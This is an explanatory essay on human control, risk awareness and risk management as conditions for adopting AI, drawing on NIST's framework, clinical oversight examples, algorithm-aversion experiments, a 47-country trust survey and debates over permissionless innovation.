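# Human control, risk awareness and risk management as conditions for adopting AI

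## What human control, risk awareness and risk management mean

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations, decisions or similar outputs for objectives that people set. This is close to the definition in the *Executive Summary* (2023) of a guide to AI risk by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Hospitals use such systems to read scans, banks to spot fraud, and shops to answer customers. An organisation adopts a system when it starts using it for a real task, where a wrong output can hurt someone. Many researchers who want AI widely adopted also believe that people must stay in control of it, know its risks and have a strategy for managing them.

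Human control is the power of identified people to decide whether, where and how an AI system acts, and to correct or stop it. Human oversight is the part of that control that people exercise while the system is in use, by monitoring it and intervening. A radiologist who corrects a scan-reading tool's report exercises oversight. A hospital that refuses to buy the tool also exercises control, but this is not oversight because the hospital has no system in use to oversee.

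Risk awareness means knowing how a system can fail in the task it is used for, and recognising such a failure when it occurs. A doctor may have learned in training that a tool misses small bleeds, for example, and still not notice when it misses one. A risk-management strategy is an organisation's established way of identifying, assessing, reducing, accepting and monitoring risks, with named people responsible.

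Each of these is weak without the others. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to see that action is needed and have enough influence over the system to carry it out. A clerk who spots a wrong decision can't correct it without the authority to do so, and a director with the power to switch the system off won't know when to use it if they never see what the system produces. An organisation uses its strategy to decide who monitors the system, what they see and what they may do about it. The strategy also depends on people recognising and reporting failures, because otherwise the organisation keeps working from its initial assumptions.

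US bank supervision has arrived at much the same combination. *Super Intelligence* (2026) is a framework for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for AI. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the framework stresses whether staff have the information, authority and practical ability to step in.

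### Three senses of "condition for adoption"

The claim that human control is a condition for adopting AI may be about law, behaviour or morality, and each kind of claim needs a different kind of support.

As a legal claim, calling the three practices conditions for adoption means that an organisation may not use an AI system without them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. A reader can check such a claim against the statute, but much official guidance is not legally binding. NIST's guide is voluntary, and Steptoe reports that the bank examiners' framework creates no enforceable standard.

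As a claim about behaviour, it means that people refuse to use a system, or to let others use it on them, until they know that someone is in charge. In its guidance, NIST expects that understanding and managing AI risks will make systems more trustworthy and so build public trust. This is plausible, but establishing it would take surveys or records of actual use. It is also possible that a customer who wants to hear that "a person checks every case" will be satisfied by the announcement, whether or not that person catches any errors.

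The moral claim holds even where no law applies and every user is content. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) argue in *AI and Human Oversight* that in medicine and criminal justice AI should support professional judgment, not replace it, because those decisions involve accountability and human dignity that an algorithm may not fully capture. They also want AI to preserve human agency, meaning people's capacity to make their own informed decisions. Their argument is strongest when the person affected is owed a reason by someone who can be held accountable for it. It is harder to defend if human review produces more wrong decisions than the machine would have made alone, which the arithmetic at the end of this section shows can happen.

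### In, on and over the loop

People usually describe the degree of human involvement by saying that a person is in, on or over "the loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information and acts on it. For example, an online shoe shop might use an AI system that takes in refund requests and acts on them.

With the owner in the loop, the AI reads each request, looks at the customer's photograph of the split sole and drafts an answer, but no money is paid until the owner presses "approve".

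With the owner on the loop, the AI pays or refuses refunds by itself while she watches a running list of its decisions. She gets an alert when a refund exceeds £100 or a customer makes a third claim in a month, and she can block or reverse the payment. The system is now an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and acts through tools such as email, databases or payments.

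When the owner is over the loop, she sets the aims: refunds within 30 days of purchase, nothing above £100, and a limit on the monthly total. Once a month she reviews the totals, the complaints and a sample of cases. Nobody looks at an individual refund unless the customer objects.

The owner catches different mistakes under each arrangement. In the loop, she can stop a wrong payment before it happens, but she spends a minute or two on each request. On the loop, she will probably miss a wrongful refusal of £30, since it sets off no alert. Over the loop, she misses nearly every individual error but may notice a pattern that no single request reveals, such as the AI refusing customers who write in poor English more often than others.

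Writers use the labels differently. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe a "human in command" who keeps ultimate authority over a system's objectives, the closest role in their scheme to a person over the loop. But their example is a researcher who approves, changes or rejects an AI's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial, and that researcher is in the loop as defined here. Asking what the person can do, and when, is safer than relying on the label.

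They match the arrangement to the risk: a person in the loop for high and medium risks, on the loop for low ones. They concede that review takes time, which an emergency ward may not have. The OCC (2026) likewise suggests that controls could tighten as the consequences of failure grow, and warns its examiners against judging risk by technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent with the power to start payments could be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. In the shoe shop, then, the moment to worry about is the one at which the AI gets access to the bank account. (The OCC prepared its own framework with the help of AI, and a person then reviewed, edited and approved the text, which puts that person in the loop.)

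### Human oversight in a radiology department

Gaube, Langer, Tim Miller and their co-authors wrote their paper after a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. In their working definition, human oversight is a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective insofar as it makes harm less likely and less severe.

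"Deliberate" in this definition means that an organisation has to assign the role to someone, train that person and give them a place in its structure, so a doctor who happens to be in the room does not count. The authors also expect oversight to involve several people, often in different departments.

Their main example is a tool that looks for acute bleeding in computed tomography (CT) scans of the head. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency clinician interprets the images and decides on treatment. A senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change in the tool's performance over time. The risks are a missed bleed, a late diagnosis and an unnecessary intervention.

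Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight of such a tool into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on one patient. Systemic oversight deals with aggregate behaviour over days or weeks, as when a designer notices drift across many scans and retrains the model. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. For example, a hospital compliance officer might use patient reports to order retraining. One person can hold several roles, so a radiologist can overrule the tool for one patient and also report a suspicious run of errors to the people who can repair it. The example also includes blunter measures, such as a governance committee restricting the tool to certain groups of patients, or the clinical lead suspending it for the affected conditions and notifying the vendor.

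The authors also distinguish three aims, in rising order of difficulty:

- Handover means that a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. If the tool cannot process a scan, the radiologist reads it unaided, and must know the patient's situation well enough to do so at once.
- Error detection means that a person identifies an inadequate output and decides whether to override it. The tool reports no bleeding, and the radiologist sees the bleed anyway.
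- Synergy means that a person overrides wrong outputs and relies on right ones, up to the point where the pair does better than either alone. Now the radiologist must also avoid overruling the tool when it is correct.

A department can succeed at handover and still fail at error detection, because staff can easily tell when a tool has crashed but may not notice when it wrongly reports a scan as clear. Detecting such errors requires risk awareness. For monitoring to succeed, the authors write, the relevant signs must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. Intervening requires authority, skill, willingness and an action that is feasible in the time left.

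The paper offers limited evidence. Its authors tried their template for documenting oversight on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, filling it in showed that with two designated overseers, neither might take responsibility. The template can therefore expose faults in a plan, but the authors did not measure whether departments that use it miss fewer bleeds, even though their own definition makes reduced harm the test.

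They acknowledge that overseers can introduce errors and biases of their own. Badly designed oversight can also make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, which creates an illusion of control. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe a related danger, the "moral crumple zone", in which the person near the machine takes the blame for a failure that began elsewhere, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

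### The risk-management cycle

Oversight covers only some risks, and someone has to decide which ones and with what resources. NIST's AI risk management framework (AI RMF) is a widely known scheme for this. Its operative part, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), sorts the work into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST expects most users to set up Govern, then start with Map and return to each function repeatedly, but it does not intend the functions as a checklist or a strict sequence.

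Govern covers people and rules. The hospital lists its AI systems, writes down who is responsible for what, trains those people and plans how it will retire a system. NIST makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI, so the hospital cannot leave these decisions to the radiologist on duty or the IT department.

In Map, the hospital establishes what the tool is for and what could go wrong. It documents the intended use, the limits of the tool's knowledge, how staff will use and oversee its output, the consequences of errors, and the likelihood and size of each effect. It also sets its risk tolerance, which is how much risk it is prepared to bear. Much of this work overlaps with an impact assessment, a written study made before use of whom a system could affect, how, and what the organisation will do about it. The hospital then makes an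 initial go/no-go decision, and can reject the tool before spending money on safeguards.

In the Measure function, the organisation tests the tool before deployment and regularly afterwards, under conditions like those on the ward. NIST wants people other than the front-line developers to take part in regular assessments. It also wants a record of the risks that the organisation cannot or will not measure, which is useful because people otherwise tend to assume that an unmeasured risk is small.

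Manage begins with another decision on whether to proceed, this time with test results in hand. The hospital ranks the risks and chooses a response to each. NIST names four options:

- mitigating the risk, for instance with a second reading of every scan that the tool scores as doubtful;
- transferring it, perhaps through insurance or a contract with the vendor;
- avoiding it, by keeping the tool away from children if nobody has tested it on them;
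- accepting it.

Monitoring continues after that. NIST asks organisations to set up mechanisms and assign responsibilities for disengaging or deactivating a system whose performance departs from its intended use. An organisation can go further and adopt a stop rule, a condition fixed in advance under which it must pause, withdraw or not release a system. The hospital might decide to take the tool offline if an audit finds more than a set number of missed bleeds in a month. Choosing the number beforehand means nobody has to argue about it once the department depends on the tool.

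Residual risk is the risk left once safeguards are in place, and someone must accept or refuse it. NIST defines it as the sum of all unmitigated risks, asks organisations to document it for those who acquire the system and those who use it, and says that it should not exceed the organisation's tolerance. Under the Govern function, the hospital's executives accept this risk, although the patients bear it. NIST partly addresses this by asking for channels through which affected people can report problems and appeal outcomes, but the organisation still sets its own tolerance. If the residual risk is too high, its leaders can add safeguards or drop the tool, but they can also raise the tolerance, because the framework is voluntary.

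NIST released version 1.0 of its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023, and its web page for the framework now lists it as under revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. Version 1.0 calls for diverse teams in risk decisions, and that provision looks likely to be removed, but the four functions do not depend on any of those references. NIST has also begun adapting the framework for critical infrastructure and published a concept note for the adaptation in April 2026.

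### Automation bias, deskilling and Bainbridge's irony

Even if the hospital has done all of this and put a competent radiologist beside the tool, two things can still weaken the check. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. For example, the radiologist might sign off on the tool's report of no bleed when a bleed is visible on the scan. Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability at a task after a machine has taken over part of it. After some years with the tool, the radiologist might no longer spot the bleed as readily. Showing the radiologist the scan before the tool's answer might help against automation bias, but a lost skill comes back only with practice.

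Gaube and colleagues add that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and that employers can worsen the problem by setting productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. A related problem is approval fatigue, in which people become less attentive when they must approve many machine actions in succession.

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, examined industrial plants where designers had automated whatever they could and left the operator to monitor the process and take over in an emergency. The operator was left with the work that designers had not managed to automate, which included the hardest cases, and got little practice because that work rarely came up. The irony is that automating routine work makes the operator's job more demanding while removing the experience it depends on. Better automation makes the problem worse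 because emergencies become even rarer. For an organisation that relies on people to take over from AI, training and regular practice without it are therefore running costs for as long as the system is in use.

### When a reviewer adds errors

Even an alert and skilled reviewer can leave an organisation worse off by overturning correct decisions. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong. A reviewer checks them all and corrects 60% of the errors, leaving 80. If the reviewer also wrongly overturns 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, that adds 98 errors. The total is then 178, a modest improvement on 200 for the work of checking 10,000 cases. If the reviewer wrongly overturns 2% of the correct decisions, that adds 196 errors and the total rises to 276, more than with no reviewer.

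| Reviewer | AI errors left | New errors | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Catches 60%, wrongly overturns 1% | 80 | 98 | 178 |
| Catches 60%, wrongly overturns 2% | 80 | 196 | 276 |
| Catches 100%, wrongly overturns 2% | 0 | 196 | 196 |
| Accepts everything | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The cause is the imbalance between 200 wrong decisions and 9,800 right ones. Let *e* be the share of AI decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

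*f* < *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*).

With *e* at 2% and *c* at 60%, the limit for *f* is about 1.2%. At a 2% rate of wrongful overturning, even a reviewer who catches every error barely reduces the total number of errors. The bottom row shows complete automation bias, where the reviewer accepts everything, the errors stay at 200, and the organisation pays for a review that catches nothing.

The limit tightens as the AI improves. Suppose a new version makes only 50 errors in 10,000 outputs. The reviewer who was useful before, correcting 60% of errors and introducing errors into 1% of correct outputs, now removes 30 errors and adds about 100. That leaves about 120 errors, compared with 50 without review. An organisation that upgrades its AI but keeps the same review procedure could lose accuracy without noticing.

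One solution is to review fewer decisions. Suppose the original AI flags 1,000 doubtful cases that contain 150 of its 200 errors. Even the careless reviewer, who catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct decisions, then removes 90 errors and adds 17. That leaves 127 errors, including the 50 in cases that nobody reviews. In this example, a person on the loop does better than the same person in the loop, provided that the flags are good.

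Counting errors also treats them as equally bad, which they seldom are, so the definition by Gaube and colleagues is right to include severity. The reviewer at 2% who sees every case removes 120 errors and adds 196, so the review still reduces total harm if the average error removed is more than about 1.6 times as bad as the average error added. That is easy to believe for head scans when the errors removed are missed bleeds and the errors added are unnecessary second scans, but it is much less clear for shoe refunds.

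To know whether a reviewer lowers or raises the total number of errors, an organisation needs to know how often the reviewer corrects the AI's wrong decisions and how often they overrule its right ones. A log of overruled decisions does not supply these rates. The reviewer who lowers the total to 178 overrules the AI 218 times. The one who raises it to 276 does so 316 times, and looks more diligent on the log alone. To tell them apart, someone must check afterwards which decisions were right.

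## Why researchers who favour AI also ask for human control

Several researchers who want AI used much more widely also ask for human control, even though it takes time and, as the arithmetic above shows, can add errors.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that good design can combine a high level of automation with a high level of human control, and that this combination improves people's performance and so leads to wider adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades. They want policymakers to help AI spread, and they expect controlling it to become a growing share of people's work.

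Sifakis (2025) is the most worried of these researchers. Joseph Sifakis holds the Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, and founded the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble. In *How humans can control risks arising from AI*, he wants new uses of AI across science, industry and services, but also global technical standards and a collective awareness of what people lose when they hand intellectual work to machines. China Daily published the essay on 3 December 2025, and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reprinted it five days later.

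Their shared argument has four premises:

1. AI does good only when people use it.
2. People keep using it only if they have good reason to trust it, and if it does not cause the kind of harm that leads to its withdrawal.
3. Human control and risk management reduce such harm.
4. They cost less than they save.

This argument is a reconstruction, and each writer emphasises different parts of it. Shneiderman says most about how control and automation fit together, Narayanan and Kapoor about adoption, and Sifakis about the risks.

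### Automation and control on separate scales

The argument would be hard to defend if more automation always meant less control, as many engineers have assumed. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank published a list of ten levels of automation that designers still use, in which each step up leaves the person with less control. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out a suggestion if a person approves, which puts that person in the loop. At level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto, which puts the person on the loop. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

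Shneiderman replaces the list with two scales, one for automation and one for human control, so that a design can score high on both. A phone camera, for example, sets the aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands, but the photographer sees the picture before taking it and can touch the screen to move the focus. He doesn't want every design to score high on both, because an airbag has to act before anyone could approve it, and people who play the piano want to play it themselves.

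Shneiderman's most detailed example is pain relief in hospital. A simple morphine drip delivers a fixed amount, with little automation and little human control. A more automated pump could set doses based on the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors, but no sensor measures how much pain the patient feels. Another design lets the patient squeeze a trigger for more. To prevent an overdose, the pump blocks a new dose for a set time after the last one, typically 6 to 10 minutes, and limits the total over one to four hours. The design he prefers keeps the trigger, uses machine learning to fit the dose to the patient and the disease, and gives the patient the reasons for the limits. Staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of these pumps and review the records.

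Shneiderman also describes how a designer can give too much control to either the machine or the person. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a later account of his framework, calls these failures over-automation and over-control. His example of over-automation is MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. The manual did not mention the software, which relied on a single sensor, and pilots had not been trained to override it. Over-control means leaving people free to make deadly mistakes that a machine could block. Aircraft designers prevent one such mistake by letting pilots engage reverse thrust only after a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

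Many of Shneiderman's success stories are lifts, thermostats and household appliances, which prove less than he wants. A lift passenger chooses the floor but does not supervise the cables, and safety comes from triply redundant systems that other people designed. High automation and high human control are compatible here because control is divided between different people. Combining them is much harder when one person has to both set the aim and catch the machine's mistakes, as a driver must in a partly automated car. Shneiderman admits that deskilling and lapses of attention remain difficult questions and that researchers still need objective measures of control. He sets 2040 as the goal for self-driving cars that combine high automation with high human control.

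Sifakis doubts that lifts are a fair model for AI. Engineers can certify a lift or an aeroplane by reasoning about its design, but nobody can explain the workings of an AI system well enough to give the same kind of guarantee. If organisations strictly applied existing risk-management principles, he writes, they would have to keep current AI out of the most critical uses. So for Sifakis, human control includes refusing to adopt a system, whereas Shneiderman mostly treats it as a design problem.

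### Benefits that depend on use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between AI methods, such as a new kind of model; applications, such as a product that reads scans; and adoption, such as a hospital changing its routines around that product. Each progresses at its own speed. They argue that adoption in safety-critical work lags decades behind what is technically possible because institutions and regulators change slowly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that AI's benefits and risks both arise when people deploy it, which gives individuals, organisations and policymakers several chances to intervene.

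For these researchers, controlling AI then becomes a job, which includes auditing, monitoring, fail-safes (which put a system into a safe state when something goes wrong) and "least privilege" (giving a system only the access its task requires). The British magazine Prospect suggests that radiology fits this pattern. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did then. This is some evidence against the prediction that AI would replace radiologists, but it doesn't show how much of their time they spend controlling AI. The clinic may employ more of them simply because it takes more scans.

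The premise that an unused model helps nobody is hard to deny, but such a model could still do harm. An attacker could steal it, for example, or it could do damage during the developer's own tests. Such worries lie behind some of the 2026 calls to slow AI development, which are discussed in the section on OpenAI. Control therefore has to begin with the developer, before any customer uses the model.

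Other critics dispute the comparison with electricity. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), points out that a technology can be new in kind even if its effects arrive gradually, though she thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a more practical problem. People moved to brain work when machines took over muscle work, and it is unclear what work would remain for them if machines took over brain work too.

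Narayanan and Kapoor propose human control, which works as long as people can judge what the systems produce. An accountant who no longer understands the accounts an AI prepares could still refuse to give it access to the bank, but could not tell whether the accounts are right.

### Trust, withdrawal and the experiments on adjustable forecasts

Harm or failure has certainly stopped the use of some systems. Google built Flu Trends to predict outbreaks so that health officials could send resources to the right places. It worked at first, but then search algorithms and users' behaviour changed in ways its programmers had not anticipated, and Google withdrew it. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft in March 2019, and the US regulator did not clear it to fly again until November 2020. But these cases are famous because the systems failed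 so visibly. We can't tell from them how many badly controlled systems stay in use for years because nobody notices the harm.

The link between trust and use is easier to test. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) studied people who could do a task themselves or leave it to a statistical model. Their 2015 experiments had already found what they called algorithm aversion. Most participants chose the model when they knew nothing about its record, but after seeing it make mistakes they were much more likely to choose human forecasts, even if they had also seen the model beat the human.

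In the first of the new studies, 288 people in a university laboratory used nine facts about each of 20 real high-school students to predict how the students had ranked in a maths test. They learned that analysts had built a model which was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. For example, it might put a student at the 60th percentile who was really near the 78th. Most participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $5. Some could use the model only as it stood, and others could change its forecasts within limits. A second study, with 816 people recruited online and a smaller bonus, tested how much freedom to change the forecasts people needed in order to choose the model.

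| What participants could do with the model's forecasts | Chose the model, first study | Chose the model, second study |
|---|---:|---:|
| Change nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 | 73% | – |
| Move each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Move each by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Move each by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |

People used the model much more when they could make changes, and how much they could change hardly mattered. Those who could make changes also made better forecasts, because more of them relied on the model, which forecast better than they did.

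The third study asked whether the effect survives experience. Another 818 people made ten forecasts by a method that the researchers assigned to them, learned how far off they had been, and then chose a method for ten more. In every group over 80% chose to use the model in some way, although they had just seen it err. Of those who had been free to adjust it in the first round, 30% now chose to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept them before. (The second group had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not yet found out how bad they were at it, which may explain part of the gap.)

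In the second round, people who adjusted the model within the 10-percentile limit were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, which was not reliably different from the model's average error of 18.2. The average error was 20.25 percentiles for people who adjusted the model without a limit and 24.5 for people who ignored it.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how user control affects accuracy. Suppose 47% of people use the model unchanged and the rest rely on their own judgement. The average error is then about 21.5. If letting people make small adjustments raises the share of users to 70%, the average error falls to about 19.9. If the same 70% can adjust without limit, it returns to about 21.5, which cancels the gain from wider use. The estimate combines choices from one study with errors from another, and people who choose a method may differ from those who don't, so the decimals are not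 reliable. But it explains why Dietvorst and colleagues recommend that managers allow limited adjustments.

This is good evidence that control leads people to adopt AI, but much weaker evidence that lasting use depends on *justified* trust. Participants wanted some control and did not seem to care whether it was enough to correct a serious error. A person who may move a forecast by only 2 percentiles can't correct one that is wrong by 40. A company could therefore persuade its staff to use AI by giving them an override button that has almost no effect.

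People also want control over forecasts made by other people. In a further experiment with 2,014 people, letting participants adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised use of the algorithm from 46% to 69% and use of another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that results may differ for other tasks and that they did not test professional forecasters. Participants in these studies also risked no more than a few dollars.

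Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova repeated the basic comparison in a 2023 paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. They mostly confirmed the earlier results but reported some trouble reproducing them. They also gave some participants a say in how the model was made. Choosing the training algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but choosing its inputs did not. Combining control over how the model was made with control over its results did not increase willingness further.

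However, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and note how readily people rely on search engines, spell-checkers and online matchmaking. This fits the 2015 experiments, where people were happy with the model until they saw it fail. Logg and colleagues also observe that companies selling algorithmic advice often go to great lengths to present it as purely human. Customers who believe this use AI because they trust what they think is a person's advice.

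### Using AI without trusting it

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence on trust outside the laboratory. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, with just over 1,000 in each country. They matched each sample to the national population by age, sex and region as far as they could.

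In the survey, 66% of respondents said they deliberately used AI on a regular basis, and 54% were wary of trusting it. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must do both. However, countries with more trust in AI also use it more. In emerging economies, 57% trust AI and 80% use it regularly, compared with 39% and 58% in advanced economies.

Over time, however, trust in AI at work has fallen in many countries as its use has grown. The team had asked similar questions in 17 of these countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Between that survey and the new one, the share of employees whose organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71%, and the share who used it at work themselves rose from 54% to 67%. Trust fell meaningfully in 10 of the 17 countries, including Brazil, where it dropped from 77% to 56%, and Japan, where it dropped from 43% to 27%.

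Use cannot depend on trust in any simple way, because these two trends happened together. Gillespie and colleagues think that people who used AI more saw more of its errors and became more careful. Participants in the forecasting experiments also lost faith after seeing errors, but many of them stopped using the model, whereas employees kept using AI. Employees may have continued because they can usually edit or discard a chatbot's output, so they already have the kind of control that made people in the experiments accept an imperfect model. Pressure may also be part of the reason, because almost half of the employees feared being left behind if they did not use AI. Two years is also a short time to judge whether use will last.

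On human control, 84% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if a person could correct, override or challenge its output. The figure was also 84% for monitoring accuracy, for training employees and for having laws in place, and 86% for a right to keep one's data out of the system. People seem to have agreed with nearly every reassuring statement at about the same rate, so it is hard to know how much the human override matters by itself. They were also predicting how they would feel about a hypothetical system.

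When employees had to choose how people and AI should share managerial decisions such as hiring and pay rises, 45% preferred a split of 75% human to 25% AI, and 29% preferred an even split. Another 14% wanted no AI at all, and only 2% wanted to leave these decisions entirely to AI.

Gillespie and colleagues go further and model what "drives" trust. Belief that laws are adequate, together with confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI, has a weight of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge of AI and −0.08 for worry about risks. Trust in turn has a weight of 0.43 on acceptance. They obtained these weights with structural equation modelling, which estimates how strong each link in an assumed set of causes would have to be to fit the answers. The direction of these links is therefore an assumption. Someone who already likes AI may be more inclined to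 believe that the law controls it adequately, and a cheerful person may rate everything highly.

The same caution applies to the simpler finding that people who trust AI at work use it more often. The correlation is 0.46, which means trust and use share about a fifth of their variation. Trust may lead people to use AI more, but using it may also build trust, and a good tool could produce both.

KPMG paid for part of the research and has an interest in the answer, since Shneiderman lists it among the accounting firms that could audit AI systems. The university team states that it worked independently. Respondents were least impressed by checks from an independent third party, at 74%, so any bias towards selling audits seems to have had little effect.

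Surveys of the public also leave out the managers who decide whether a company buys AI. In *Does Information about AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns and Intent to Adopt AI?* (2022), Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Benjamin Larsen, Yong Suk Lee and Michael Webb showed more than a thousand US managers randomly chosen information about different kinds of AI regulation, and compared their answers with those of managers who saw none. Managers who read about regulation attached more importance to safety, privacy, bias and transparency, and intended to adopt less AI. They planned to spend more on developing an AI strategy, including its ethical side, and less on things like training employees or buying software.

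Because the researchers assigned the information at random, this result is evidence of cause and effect, which the survey of 47 countries can't provide. It counts against the claim that safeguards promote adoption. But the experiment measured intentions rather than purchases, and it tested the effect of information about regulation, not of a working system of control. A manager who has just read about new legal duties may wait a year and then buy something better. The two results are also compatible, since a law could reassure customers and still discourage the manager who has to comply with it.

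### Whether control reduces harm

Even if people want control, it still has to prevent harm, and having a person watch a machine gives little assurance that it will. The section on the EU AI Act covers whether overseers catch errors. The survey of 47 countries gives reason to doubt that written rules are enough. About half of employees who use AI said they had put company information, such as sales or customer data, into public AI tools. Gillespie and colleagues found such conduct more common where employers had banned generative AI (67%) or had a policy on it (56%) than where there was no policy (33%).

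Bans probably do not cause leaks. Employers may introduce them because staff are already misusing AI, and employees who have been told the rules are better at recognising when they have broken them. Still, two-thirds of employees under a ban reported doing the kind of thing it was meant to prevent.

Human control can also exist only in name and make people less careful. A carmaker can say that the driver is in control while the driver is looking at a phone. Sifakis gives the example of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", which requires active supervision by the driver despite its name. Shneiderman had likewise objected to the name of Tesla's earlier "Autopilot" because drivers who believe it will relax. Sifakis counts overconfidence, fading skills and confusion about which mode the car is in among the human risks of automated driving.

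An organisation has other means of control besides vigilance. A pain pump blocks a second dose requested too soon, whoever requests it. A company can likewise limit what an AI system may spend, or deny it access to customer data, and neither limit depends on somebody paying attention at the right moment. Shneiderman adds records of what the system did, reviews of near misses, and independent bodies that can inspect these controls. These measures work best when the dangerous action is easy to define in advance, as with a maximum dose of morphine. For harms that are harder to define, such as misleading legal advice, somebody has to know enough to recognise the bad answer.

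Risk awareness therefore matters even where the technical limits are good, but most people have had little help with it. In the survey, 61% had no training in AI, yet three in five said they could use it effectively. Among employees who use it, 66% had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes at work because of it. These figures are self-reported, and people may be embarrassed to admit such things, so the true figures could be higher.

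Sifakis is more concerned about a slower kind of damage, which he calls cognitive outsourcing. People who delegate their thinking to machines may lose some of their capacity for criticism and their sense of responsibility, and may come to think alike. No single wrong answer would reveal this, so he asks for *collective* awareness. His essay offers no measurements, but in the survey about half of employees said they regularly let AI do a task instead of learning to do it, and four in five students who use AI in their studies said they put in less effort because they could rely on it. A survey can't establish whether this makes them worse at thinking.

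### Permissionless innovation and the cost of delay

*Permissionless Innovation* (2014), by the American policy analyst Adam Thierer, is the best-known statement of the opposing view. Thierer argues that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to make a strong case that serious harm will follow. He warns that if officials plan around the worst case, the best outcomes will never happen. He would deal with most harms as they appear, through lawsuits, existing law, education and people's ability to adapt.

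He can accept that AI does good only when people use it, but he uses this point to dispute the claim that control does more good than harm. If the benefits come from use, every month of waiting loses some of them. He and Ryan Hagemann applied the point to driverless cars in *Removing Roadblocks to Intelligent Vehicles and Driverless Cars* (2015), which treats deaths in ordinary traffic as a reason not to hold the technology back. Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule* makes a similar case about users. It argues that once self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, refusing to ride in them will lead to avoidable deaths, and that hospitals and schools already get worse results by ignoring better decision tools. Delay also means lost income. In organisations that use AI, 67% of employees told Gillespie and colleagues that it had made work more efficient and 46% that it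 had increased revenue-generating activity, although these figures reflect employees' impressions, not financial records.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with much of this. In slides on their essay, Narayanan presents "hasty adoption" and "runaway bureaucracy" as opposite dangers, and summarises the advice to policymakers as "improve resilience and promote diffusion". *AI as Normal Technology* warns that drastic interventions based on fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Thierer about how much control organisations should build in from the start.

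An example shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose a diagnostic tool would save 20 lives a year if it works, and that a six-month test would reveal any serious flaw. Waiting for the test costs 10 lives if the tool is sound. If the tool is flawed, it causes 40 extra deaths a year, and without the test nobody notices for two years, so that 80 people die. With *p* as the probability of a flaw, the test saves more lives than it costs if

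80*p* > 10(1 − *p*),

that is, if *p* is above about 11%. At 20% the test saves 8 lives on balance. At 5% it costs between 5 and 6, and Thierer is right.

Suppose the hospital monitors the tool closely enough to find the flaw within three months of use. The flaw would then kill 10 people instead of 80, and the test would be worth the delay only if *p* is above 50%. Good monitoring during use makes it safer to start early, so someone who wants AI's benefits soon has a reason to pay for human oversight and to prefer it to long approval procedures.

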